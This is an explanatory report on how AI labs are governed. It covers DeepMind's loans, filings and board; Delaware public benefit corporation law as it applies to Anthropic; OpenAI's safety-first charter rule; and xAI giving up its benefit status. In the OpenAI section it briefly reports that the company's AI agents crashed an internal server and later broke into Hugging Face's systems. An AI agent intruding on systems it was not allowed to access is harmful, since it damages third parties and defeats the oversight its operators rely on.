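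It spent the last months of 2019 handing its assets to its parent company. Its distributions for the year came to $75.4 billion, compared with $22.9 billion in 2018, and it reported all of its turnover, expenses and profit as coming from discontinued operations. The DeepMind loans, at about $1.5 billion, were equal to only 2% of what it distributed. DeepMind's own ownership changed in the same months:

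| 2019 | DeepMind | Google Ireland Holdings |
|---|---|---|
| August | DeepMind Holdings' first officers take up their posts (30 August) | |
| October | Allots shares (24 October) and files papers for a capital reduction (28 October) | Receives intangible assets from a subsidiary and passes them to its parent |
| November | DeepMind Holdings replaces Alphabet as the registered controller (4 November) | Distributes financial assets of $15.4 billion and intangible assets of $171 million |
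| December | | Distributes debt securities worth $26.7 billion and other net assets of $3.0 billion |

The August date comes from Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED (12181850)*. The table leaves out the $30.0 billion in dividends and distributions that Google Ireland Holdings paid during the year.

CompTrack lists two shareholders of DeepMind: DeepMind Holdings, with one share, and Google Ireland Holdings, with none. The second entry suggests Google Ireland Holdings used to own shares in DeepMind and gave them up. If so, DeepMind's lender was also one of its owners, which would explain why DeepMind treated the waiver as a capital contribution. It would also mean the reorganization moved DeepMind out of a company that Alphabet was emptying.

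The press reports do not give the month of the waiver, but DeepMind's capital reduction suggests it may have come by 28 October 2019. On that date, all of DeepMind's directors signed a solvency statement, as the capital reduction procedure required. The statement declares that the company can pay its debts now and will be able to pay them as they fall due over the next year. Making one without reasonable grounds is a criminal offence. The directors would have found it much easier to sign if Google Ireland Holdings had already waived the loans, though a promise of support from the parent might have been enough.

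The reorganization doesn't fully explain why Alphabet chose to cancel DeepMind's debt. Google Ireland Holdings could have passed the loans to its parent, as it did with billions of dollars of other financial assets, and DeepMind would have owed the same money to a different company. Perhaps Alphabet didn't expect DeepMind to repay the money, or wanted the new holding company to start with a subsidiary free of old debts.

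On balance, "subsidy" is a fair description and "rescue" probably isn't. Alphabet had already borne the cost by lending money to a company that was losing it. The group acknowledged that cost by waiving the debt at a convenient moment, when it was reorganizing both the lender and the borrower. A waiver in October or November 2019 would support this account, while one early in the year, before DeepMind Holdings had any officers, would weaken it. DeepMind's 2019 accounts are the first place to look for the date.

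### What each kind of support commits the parent to

Alphabet has supported DeepMind with loans, the waiver, service fees and a yearly letter of support. These differ in how much they promise and for how long:

| Support | Given by | Commitment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Google Ireland Holdings, until 2019 | None beyond the money already lent, which DeepMind has to repay | Until the due date, or until the lender asks if the loan is repayable on demand |
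| Waiver | Google Ireland Holdings, in 2019 | Giving up about £1.1 billion | Permanent for that sum, with no promise about later losses |
| Service fees | Alphabet companies that DeepMind does not name | Paying for research under service agreements | Not disclosed |
| Letter of support | Google LLC | Enough money for DeepMind to pay its creditors on time | At least twelve months from the approval of the accounts |

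A loan gives the parent the most control, especially if the parent can demand repayment at any time. It also weakens the subsidiary's balance sheet, because each new loan used to cover a loss adds to its debts. A waiver permanently removes the debt but provides no new money. If DeepMind had kept losing money after 2019, it would soon have needed more loans.

It didn't need them because of the service fees, which have been by far the largest source of money since then. DeepMind's turnover from 2021 to 2024 was £5.3 billion, nearly five times the amount waived. Because the fees exceed its costs, DeepMind no longer builds up losses for Alphabet to cover later.

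DeepMind doesn't disclose how long the service agreements last, how much notice either side must give to end them, or whether they set a minimum payment. If the fees stopped, DeepMind could not keep going for long on its own resources. Its net assets at the end of 2024 equaled about six months of that year's administration expenses. Even those resources depend on the group, because two-thirds of DeepMind's total assets was money that other Alphabet companies owed it.

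The letter of support is the only explicit promise about the future in the accounts. Directors must decide each year whether their company is a "going concern", meaning it can be expected to stay in business for at least the next twelve months. If it cannot, they may have to prepare the accounts on a different basis, for example by valuing its assets at what they would fetch in a quick sale. DeepMind's directors base their conclusion on written assurances from Google LLC, the American company through which Alphabet owns DeepMind Holdings.

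The letter doesn't indicate financial trouble, because DeepMind cited the same assurances in its accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024, when it was profitable and its short-term assets were several times its short-term debts. Most of those assets are claims on the rest of the group, so it makes sense for the directors to get the group's backing in writing.

The promise is also narrower than a commitment to fund DeepMind's research. As DeepMind describes it, Google LLC will provide "adequate financial support" so that DeepMind can pay its creditors on time. DeepMind mentions no sum, number of staff or research programme. Google LLC could keep this promise while closing most of the lab, as long as it ensured that DeepMind's creditors were paid.

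It is also unclear whether a creditor could enforce the promise in court, because that depends heavily on the letter's exact wording, and DeepMind summarizes the letter without publishing it. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a parent company had told a bank that its policy was to make sure its subsidiary could always meet its debts. The subsidiary collapsed, and England's Court of Appeal ruled that the parent had only described its policy at the time, not made a binding promise. Google LLC's letter may be worded more firmly, but DeepMind's summary isn't detailed enough to tell.

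Each assurance covers at least twelve months from the day the directors approve the accounts, not from the end of the financial year. The directors approved the 2022 accounts on 28 September 2023, the 2023 accounts on 24 September 2024 and the 2024 accounts on 23 July 2025, so each new assurance began before the previous one's minimum period had ended. The latest of these minimum periods ended on 23 July 2026. Any newer assurance should appear in the going concern paragraph of the 2025 accounts, along with the date the directors approved them.

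## Finding out who controls DeepMind

Two directors approved DeepMind's accounts for 2024. Companies House lists them as Kenneth Yi, an attorney with an address at Google's headquarters in California, and Valentine Bohan, a business executive with an address in Dublin. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026, left the company's board in 2014. The registry is a good guide to who has legal power over the company, but not to who directs its research.

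### The board since 2014

The "People" page for a UK company lists its past and present directors and secretaries, with the dates they served. (A secretary handles filings and other legal paperwork.) All six of DeepMind's directors resigned on 24 January 2014, when Google bought the company. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were the founders. The other three were Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, Luke Nosek, a venture capitalist, and Bart Swanson, listed only as an "executive".

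| Date | Left the board | Joined the board |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2014 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Tallinn, Nosek, Swanson | Kenneth Yi, Graham Law, Daniel Brunton |
| 16 November 2015 | Law | Ronan Harris |
| 7 June 2016 | Brunton | |
| 25 October 2022 | Harris | |
| 29 December 2022 | | Valentine Bohan |

Law, Harris and Bohan all gave Google's Dublin offices as their address. Brunton, a solicitor, shared an address with DeepMind's new secretary, a company belonging to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The table leaves out Paul Manicle. He joined and left on the same day in November 2015, possibly because of a paperwork error.

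Yi was the only director for nine weeks in late 2022. The law allows a private company to have a single director, but this would have been odd if the board were really supervising a lab that spent £1 billion that year.

A buyer usually appoints its own people to the acquired company's board, so the changes in 2014 aren't evidence that Google pushed the founders aside. Hassabis ran the lab for another twelve years without a board seat.

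The word "Active" beside a director's name at Companies House can mislead, because it means only that the registry has no record of a resignation. The registry still lists Bohan as active at DeepMind Labs Limited, the dissolved company with a similar number to DeepMind Holdings.

### From DeepMind Holdings up to Alphabet

DeepMind Holdings replaced Alphabet as DeepMind's registered controller in November 2019. Companies House lists the holding company as having "75% or more" of the votes. Someone who saw only this page might wrongly think that Alphabet had sold the lab.

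The change results from the registration rules. A UK company generally has to register only its nearest corporate owner that must itself disclose who controls it. Alphabet qualified because its shares trade on a US exchange, and any companies between it and DeepMind presumably did not. When Alphabet put a new UK company directly above DeepMind, that company replaced Alphabet on the register. The start date of Alphabet's old entry, 6 April 2016, also doesn't show when its control began, because that is the date the UK's register of controllers began.

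"75% or more" is the highest band on the form, so it can mean either a dominant owner or a sole one. In its 2024 accounts, DeepMind describes itself as a wholly owned subsidiary of DeepMind Holdings. Google LLC is above DeepMind Holdings, and Alphabet is at the top.

Companies House lists two directors of DeepMind Holdings, Yi and Manicle, whose occupation is "regional controller", a senior accounting job. Yi is also one of DeepMind's two directors. If DeepMind Holdings, as DeepMind's owner, wanted to replace them, Yi would help make that decision and could lose a seat because of it.

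The chain of companies ends at Alphabet, but control of Alphabet depends on its share classes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held just over half of Alphabet's votes in recent years, through shares that carry ten votes each. The current figure is in Alphabet's annual proxy statement, which is free on EDGAR.

### What the directors must do

Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 sets out the main duty of a UK director. Directors must act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so they must "have regard" to six matters:

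- the long-term consequences of their decisions
- the interests of employees
- relationships with suppliers, customers and others
- the effect on the community and the environment
- the company's reputation for high standards of conduct
- fairness between shareholders

DeepMind has one shareholder, so in practice its directors have to promote the company's success for Alphabet's benefit. They can give weight to the public interest, but the law does not make it an equal goal. If a company's own purposes go beyond benefiting its shareholders, however, its directors must pursue those purposes instead.

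Large companies must publish a yearly statement on how their directors met this duty. DeepMind includes its statement in its accounts, and Alphabet posts a separate copy, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, on its investor website. DeepMind's directors wrote that they had intended to promote "the long-term success of the Company". They repeated the lab's mission of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity but did not describe it as a legal purpose that changed their duty.

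In its only sentence about employees, DeepMind says that other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce. This gives those companies a good deal of power over the lab, because an employer can hire, dismiss and reassign researchers without a decision by DeepMind's board. One of the main business risks DeepMind lists is that other group companies may fail to attract and keep talent.

The most revealing passage is under "Business relationships". The directors leave day-to-day operational decisions to "management", whom they do not name. During the year, management gives Alphabet's board information on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance, which DeepMind's directors also receive. This suggests that the information is meant mainly for Alphabet's board.

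Much of this statement is standard text. DeepMind opened its 2023 version with the same words, and companies rarely use these statements to describe real disagreements. The staff recharges in the accounts support the claim about employment, but the accounts don't confirm how information reaches the Alphabet board or how detailed it is.

### The ethics board and the bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind, it promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the lab's technology. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) noted that the board's membership and exact powers had never been clear. It also cited a 2019 report in The Economist that the board would own any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) that DeepMind created.

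DeepMind's leaders later sought more independence for the company as a whole. Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended several years of talks on this, and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April. The founders had suggested, among other things, a legal structure like a non-profit's. According to people familiar with the plans, they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. *Worth Knowing*, a news summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, added that DeepMind had wanted more control over research decisions.

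Google reportedly replied that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab. That was a reasonable objection, given the losses Alphabet had covered, but it didn't address the founders' concern about who should control a very powerful technology. If anything, a lab that depends on one company for all its money needs a formal safeguard more, because it has little other bargaining power.

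A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and continued to have "operational autonomy". The spokesperson effectively confirmed that the two sides had considered alternatives, but Olson relied on unnamed sources for the non-profit proposal and Google's reasons for rejecting it.

Olson also reported that DeepMind's future work would instead be overseen by Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior Google executives. Such a council may catch problems that researchers miss, but most of its members work for the company whose decisions it reviews. DeepMind's founders had wanted to take control away from a single company, and this arrangement leaves it with Google.

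### Looking for a safeguard in the filings

Any safeguard that Google and DeepMind wrote into the company's constitution should appear in its articles of association. These are a UK company's internal rules and the closest equivalent to an American charter. Companies House publishes them, and a company that amends its articles must file the new version within 15 days.

A safeguard could take several forms, and the accounts and the register of controllers are enough to test some of them:

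| Possible safeguard | What DeepMind's records show |
|---|---|
| A special share with a veto for an outside body | DeepMind has issued one ordinary share, which carries one vote "without restrictions" |
| Conversion into a company limited by guarantee, a common form for UK non-profits, with no shareholders | DeepMind is still a company limited by shares |
| An outside panel with the right to appoint most of the directors | DeepMind Holdings is the only registered controller |
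| A public purpose in the articles | The directors mention none in their section 172 statement, but only the articles can settle it |
| An "entrenched" rule, which shareholders can change only under special conditions | The articles would contain it, and the filing list should include a notice on form CC01 |

The most useful versions of the articles to check are those in force after the purchase in January 2014, after the reorganization in late 2019 and after the talks ended in April 2021. A public purpose or an entrenched rule would be important evidence of what Google had agreed to, but it wouldn't protect the lab much against Alphabet.

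Shareholders can normally change a company's articles with 75% of the votes. Entrenching a rule in the articles makes it harder to change, but the Companies Act still allows the change if every shareholder agrees. DeepMind's only shareholder is DeepMind Holdings, an Alphabet subsidiary, so Alphabet could remove any rule it disliked. For the articles to bind Alphabet, someone outside the group would probably need to own a share in DeepMind, as the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board owns stock in Anthropic.

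A private contract might have bound Google more firmly. If the founders made the ethics board a condition of the sale, they may have been able to sue Google for breaking its promise. Neither side would normally have had to file such a contract at Companies House, so its absence there is not evidence that it never existed.

The Economist's claim is even harder to test, because it concerned who would own a future technology, and Companies House does not record who owns software. DeepMind might not own its models, because customers who pay for contract research often own the results. DeepMind's unpublished service agreements with other Alphabet companies would show who owns the models.

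DeepMind Holdings was created in August 2019, probably while the independence talks were under way, but the breakup of Google Ireland Holdings, the Alphabet company that had lent DeepMind money, better explains the timing. DeepMind Holdings is unlikely to have been a by-product of the talks, because both of its first directors had Google addresses and it took over the same powers that Alphabet had held.

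### Who directs the research

Google changed DeepMind's leadership in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis would become chairman of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, would run it as a senior vice president and report to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include the development of Google's Gemini models, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). None of these responsibilities requires a seat on the board of DeepMind Technologies Limited, and Kavukcuoglu does not appear in the company's list of past and present directors.

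Hassabis told staff that he had personally decided to hand over the daily work to leave time for "the big picture". Fortune (2026) described the change as Pichai's reshuffle and reported that employees said it shifted power back to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. The two accounts could both be true, since Hassabis may have chosen to step back while Pichai chose what would replace the old role. Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab.

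The "operational autonomy" that DeepMind described in 2021 may have been real. Researchers can have wide freedom even when a parent company owns every share, and Hassabis's long tenure suggests that Google often found it sensible to leave the lab's leaders alone. But this freedom depended on Google's continued consent, unless a private contract protected it. By 2026 Google could give the lab a new head and a new reporting line without changing the company's directors or share ownership.

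Announcements, staff memos and press reports are better sources than Companies House on who runs the research. Job titles can make it hard to tell running the research from sitting on the registered company's board. Hassabis's new post as "chairman", for example, is in Google DeepMind, the business unit, and doesn't carry a seat on that board. If he rejoined the board, the company would have to notify Companies House within 14 days, and an AP01 form would appear in the filing list.

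## Checking what a public benefit clause requires

Anthropic's directors have a wider legal duty than DeepMind's because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). How much this duty matters depends partly on the wording of the public purpose in the company's charter, but more on whether anyone can sue to enforce the duty.

### The purpose in Anthropic's charter

Delaware requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in the part of its charter that states its business or purpose. Willison found that Anthropic's 2021 charter committed the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, end with "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same wording for the charter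 as amended in September 2026, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus paraphrases it closely. The post's author expected one more amendment just before the share offering closed, so the version to check is the one in force after the listing.

The clause does not define "responsibly". It sets no safety budget, no test a model must pass before release and no conditions under which the company must stop. The newer ending may help a director who wants to delay a model because of a danger that is years away. But a director who wants to release the model sooner to speed up medical research could also appeal to humanity's long-term benefit.

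Under the clause, developing AI is also part of the benefit. A board that wanted to stop training new models altogether would have to argue that responsible development can sometimes mean stopping, which is reasonable but not easy to argue from the wording.

Anthropic describes its mission differently elsewhere. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes a line from the company's filings about helping to bring humanity "safely" into an era of transformative AI. The charter clause doesn't contain the word "safely". A misleading statement in a prospectus can expose a company to claims from investors, but the charter and Delaware law set the directors' duties. Ortutay gives the example of Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", which was featured in the company's 2004 prospectus but had no legal force there.

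### The three interests

Delaware's rules for these companies are short. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* contains all of them, in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporate law. Under section 365(a), the board must run the company in a way that balances:

- the stockholders' pecuniary (financial) interests
- the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct
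- the public benefit named in the charter

The law doesn't rank or weight these interests, or define who counts as "materially affected". For an AI company, this could include its employees, its users, people whose jobs its products change, and victims of a cyberattack its models helped carry out. These groups can want different things, so directors may have to choose among them as well as between the public and stockholders.

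Balancing interests is compulsory for directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs). Gadinis (2026), in the Fortune article *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes a July 2026 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The court wrote that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of PBCs "must balance" that interest with others.

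The difference is clearest when someone offers to buy the company. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation of the company, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the public against the price.

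### How the law protects directors' judgment

Section 365(b) makes it hard to challenge the balance that directors choose. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is "both informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To be informed and disinterested, the director must have looked at the relevant facts and have no personal stake in the outcome. A court applying this test doesn't ask whether another balance would have been better for humanity.

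Suppose Larch Labs, the invented AI company, were a Delaware PBC with the same purpose as Anthropic. It has a new model ready, but its safety team wants three more months to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The delay would cost $30 million in sales. The directors read the team's report and the sales forecast, discuss both, and vote to wait. A stockholder who sued over the lost sales would almost certainly lose.

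If the directors read the same papers and voted to release the model at once, with extra monitoring, the law would probably protect that decision too, because a sensible person could approve it. Larch's directors would lose that protection if they had refused to read the safety report, or if the director with the deciding vote owned a business that would profit from the launch.

Section 365(c) expressly provides that owning shares in the PBC does not by itself create a conflict of interest for a director. This matters at a company whose founders sit on the board and own a lot of its stock.

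Section 365(c) also limits the penalties. Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director without a conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong is not considered disloyal or in bad faith for the purpose of that exemption, unless the charter says otherwise. If the charter contains the usual exemption, a stockholder who wins could therefore expect a court order about the decision rather than money from the directors.

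### The report to stockholders

At least once every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 requires four things in it:

- the objectives the board has set
- the standards it has adopted for measuring progress
- factual information on how the company has done by those standards
- an assessment of its success

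The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so it can pick ones it expects to meet. An AI company could count the safety papers it publishes or the releases it delays, and these counts might give very different impressions. The law doesn't require an outside assessor. Ortutay reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

The law also doesn't require the company to publish the statement or file it with the state, so the Anthropic records you can order from Delaware won't include one. Anthropic has had a public benefit clause since 2021 and should have given its private investors at least two statements by now. The listing makes future ones much easier to get, because anyone who buys a share becomes a stockholder.

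A charter or bylaws (a company's internal rules) can add to these duties by requiring the company to report more often, publish its reports, or use a third-party standard or certification. A company that adopts all of these requirements gives outsiders much more to check than one that follows the legal minimum.

### Who can sue

Under Section 365(b), directors of a PBC owe no duty to people simply because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Neither the intended beneficiaries nor people harmed by an AI model can therefore sue the directors for balancing the three interests badly, though people harmed may have a claim under other laws, such as those on defective products. The PBC statute also gives no enforcement role to the state's attorney general.

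That leaves stockholders, and section 367 bars most of them from suing. In a private PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they must together own at least 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less.

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* gives Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 as $965 billion, after a funding round that raised $65 billion. At that valuation, the 2% stake needed to bring a suit was worth $19.3 billion. An investor who had put $10 billion into the round would have owned only about 1% and would have needed other shareholders to join the suit.

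Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. From that day the $2 million test applied. At the May valuation, it cut the minimum stake to about one part in 480,000 of the company:

| Company | Value of 2% | Minimum stake for a suit |
|---|---|---|
| Private, worth $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
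| Listed, worth $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $2 million |
| Listed, worth $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The $19.3 billion is approximate because the law goes by the number of shares, and some classes are worth more than others. For a listed company worth more than about $100 million, the percentage no longer matters.

Stockholders can combine their holdings to reach the $2 million, so a hundred people with $20,000 in shares each could sue together. A charity or a wealthy person worried about AI safety could also buy enough shares to qualify. When Anthropic was private, outsiders had no practical way to buy that many shares.

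The low threshold also lets investors who care only about profit sue the directors for giving too little weight to stockholders' financial interests. These investors probably outnumber those who would sue over the public benefit. Section 365(b) protects the directors against both kinds of suit.

Stockholders must also meet the ordinary rules for derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. They must generally have owned shares when the board made the decision they are challenging, so someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 could not use such a suit to contest a model release from that summer.

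Stockholders in a traditional Delaware corporation need no minimum stake to bring a derivative suit, according to H2O, an online library of law casebooks. Delaware therefore gave PBC directors a wider duty but made it harder for small stockholders to enforce.

### Limits to look for in the charter and bylaws

A company can add its own restrictions on lawsuits. None appear on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, but companies put such terms in the charter and bylaws, which they attach to a Form S-1 as exhibits numbered from 3.1. Delaware does not keep bylaws on file, so these exhibits are often the public's first chance to read a newly listed company's bylaws.

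| Term to search for | What it would change |
|---|---|
| "Exclusive forum" | Where stockholders can sue |
| "Limitation of liability" | Whether directors can owe damages for careless decisions |
| "Good faith" or "loyalty", near the public benefit clause | Whether the company has given up the protection in section 365(c) |
| "Derivative" or "arbitration" | Any extra hurdle before a suit can reach a court |

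Delaware law limits these terms. A company can require stockholders to bring claims about directors' duties in Delaware, but it can't bar them from suing there. It also can't make a stockholder who loses such a case pay the company's legal fees. The PBC statute doesn't provide for a company to raise the $2 million threshold, so a clause raising it would be open to challenge.

Exclusive forum clauses are common, so a reader could infer little from one about Anthropic's attitude to its mission. A clause that waived the protection in section 365(c) would matter far more, because directors could then be personally liable for failing to balance the three interests.

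### OpenAI's stricter rule on safety

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later ran its business through a for-profit company that the non-profit controlled. In 2025 it proposed turning that company into a PBC. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the plan, objected that the default duties of a PBC's directors would not put the mission above everything else. The group argued that the new company's charter would have to give the mission that priority, as the existing company's operating agreement did.

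The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had to be satisfied before the change could go ahead. Delaware's registry approved a 30-page charter for OpenAI Group PBC on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a page from a company-formation service. A plain copy of the charter costs $68 at Delaware's rates.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI's non-profit, describes the charter's rule on safety. On "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Delaware News (2025), the state government's press service, lists the same condition among those that Delaware's attorney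 general secured.

OpenAI's directors must therefore disregard stockholders' interests when deciding on safety and security. The normal three-way balance applies to other decisions. If Larch, the invented company, had OpenAI's rule, its directors could not count the $30 million in lost sales as a reason to release the model early.

The directors could still vote to release the model. The rule excludes stockholders' financial interests from the decision, but directors may believe that releasing a model quickly serves humanity, or that the revenue will pay for work that does. The second argument comes close to letting those interests back into the decision, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether directors believed it or were using it as an excuse.

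The rule's legal basis is also in some doubt. The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, which lets a charter alter the board's usual authority. But section 365(a) requires the directors of every PBC to balance all three interests. A stockholder might argue that a charter can't remove one of them, and only a court could settle the point.

Other conditions give the rule more force than a clause in a charter would have alone:

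- The non-profit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The PBC can't amend the article of its charter containing the mission without the non-profit's written approval.
- The non-profit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the mission, a change of control or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors.
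- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The notice period gives the attorney general time to object but not the power to veto a change. The list of changes that need notice also omits deleting the safety rule while leaving the mission alone, although that would contradict the memorandum's statement that the charter contains the rule. Any dispute goes to the state court in San Francisco, so a public official can take OpenAI to court without owning shares, which PBC law doesn't provide for in Anthropic's case.

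It is unclear how many decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The memorandum includes all decisions of the safety committee, but this helps only partly because the limits of the committee's authority are not public either. The rule might cover only the final approval of a model, or it might also cover how the company supervises models during training.

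Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. However, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had resumed cyber evaluations in July 2026 after its AI agents crashed an internal server, shortly before agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

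The group also found that Kolter was still the only non-profit director who did not sit on the PBC's board. If the non-profit's directors used their power to dismiss the PBC's board, they would mostly be removing themselves. DeepMind and its holding company have a similar overlap, but it matters less because Alphabet controls both.

### How xAI dropped its status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the law. xAI's stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. This is even broader than Anthropic's clause and doesn't mention AI. Nevada also required xAI to publish a report every year, with an outside assessment of the company's impact, so on paper xAI had a stricter reporting duty than Delaware imposes on Anthropic.

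The company gave up this status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays a CNBC report based on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. The change was on file at the registry, but the press did not report it until 2025. Registries don't announce such filings, so anyone who relies on a company's PBC status should recheck the record from time to time.

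xAI is no longer an independent company. Gadinis writes that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, absorbed it before filing a prospectus in June 2026. SpaceX's charter is now the place to look for any public purpose that binds the combined business.

A Delaware PBC can give up its PBC status in much the same way. Until 2020, the state required a two-thirds vote of stockholders. Now the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the voting stock approves it, unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through the Class F share, enough to supply that majority by themselves. The board would still have to propose the change, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

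| | Anthropic | OpenAI Group PBC | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public purpose | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | None under Nevada's benefit corporation law since May 2024 |
| Stockholders' money in safety decisions | Directors balance it against other interests | Directors may not consider it | No benefit corporation duty to weigh against it |
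| Who can act if directors ignore the purpose | Stockholders with $2 million of shares | The non-profit, by removing directors, and California's attorney general, through the memorandum | Nobody under that law |
| Required report | To stockholders, every two years | To the public, every year | None under that law |

### Whether the clause compels spending on safety

A company could follow every rule in Delaware's PBC law while spending very little on safety. If Anthropic's directors studied the evidence and devoted 1% of the company's spending to safety research, a stockholder would have great difficulty showing that no sensible person could approve that figure. The same would be true of 30%. The clause's presence in the charter is therefore not evidence of how much the company spends on safety.

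A company doesn't always need the clause to spend on safety either. The directors of a traditional company can pay for safety work if they believe it will protect the company's reputation or prevent lawsuits, and courts rarely second-guess such judgments. They run into legal trouble when they openly put the public ahead of stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, justified a defensive measure by their wish to keep serving its community instead of maximizing profit. The Court of Chancery rejected the measure.

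The best reply is that the duty to balance still binds directors. If they never discussed the public benefit, they could not claim to have made an informed decision and would lose the protection of section 365(b). This gives them a reason to commission safety assessments, read them and record their reasoning. Now that Anthropic is listed, many more stockholders can afford to test whether they did. But the duty is mainly to consider safety properly. It compels spending only in extreme cases, such as when a board knows of a grave danger and does nothing.

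The permission also matters when safety is expensive. Gadinis cites the letter in Anthropic's prospectus in which the founders recount how the company held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Directors of a traditional company might have worried that describing a decision this way would invite a lawsuit, but the permission gave Anthropic's directors a legal answer.

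This example suggests that the clause caused the delay but doesn't prove it. The letter is part of a prospectus, which is meant to sell shares, and Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be careful. Gadinis notes that its biggest clients are enterprises such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, and that it sells them trust and predictability. Mowshowitz argues that the prospectus as a whole, in contrast to the letter, plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

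Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. There are few precedents. The other listed PBCs, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller and do not face decisions about releasing dangerous technology.

OpenAI's charter shows that a company can write a stricter rule. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes only the ordinary three-way balance. An amendment that barred directors from considering profit in safety decisions would be a much stronger commitment than the present clause, even though it is unclear how a court would treat it.

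Stricter rules can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board already had a legal duty to put the mission first when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The board had cited a lack of candour, not a dispute over safety, so this was not a direct test of the mission. But the directors could not make the dismissal last, even though they had the legal authority to dismiss him.

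## Testing the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Requiring directors to weigh the public benefit may do little if investors alone choose those directors. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to change whom its directors answer to. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Their power depends on who chooses them, which directors they elect, what Anthropic must tell them in advance, and who can overrule them.

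For three years, outsiders had to work out the trust's powers from a company announcement, an article by the trust's lawyers and copies of the charter from Delaware. The October 2026 prospectus and its exhibits supplied much of the missing information.

### The 2023 design

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the 2021 documents for Anthropic's first large investment round (Series A). The committee was to elect its first director in 2023, and Anthropic turned it into a trust before then.

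In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic argued that the usual rules give directors an incentive to favour investors, even in a public benefit corporation, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. It thought this mattered most when a company's actions affect people who have no contract with it, and expected AI to have very large effects of that kind.

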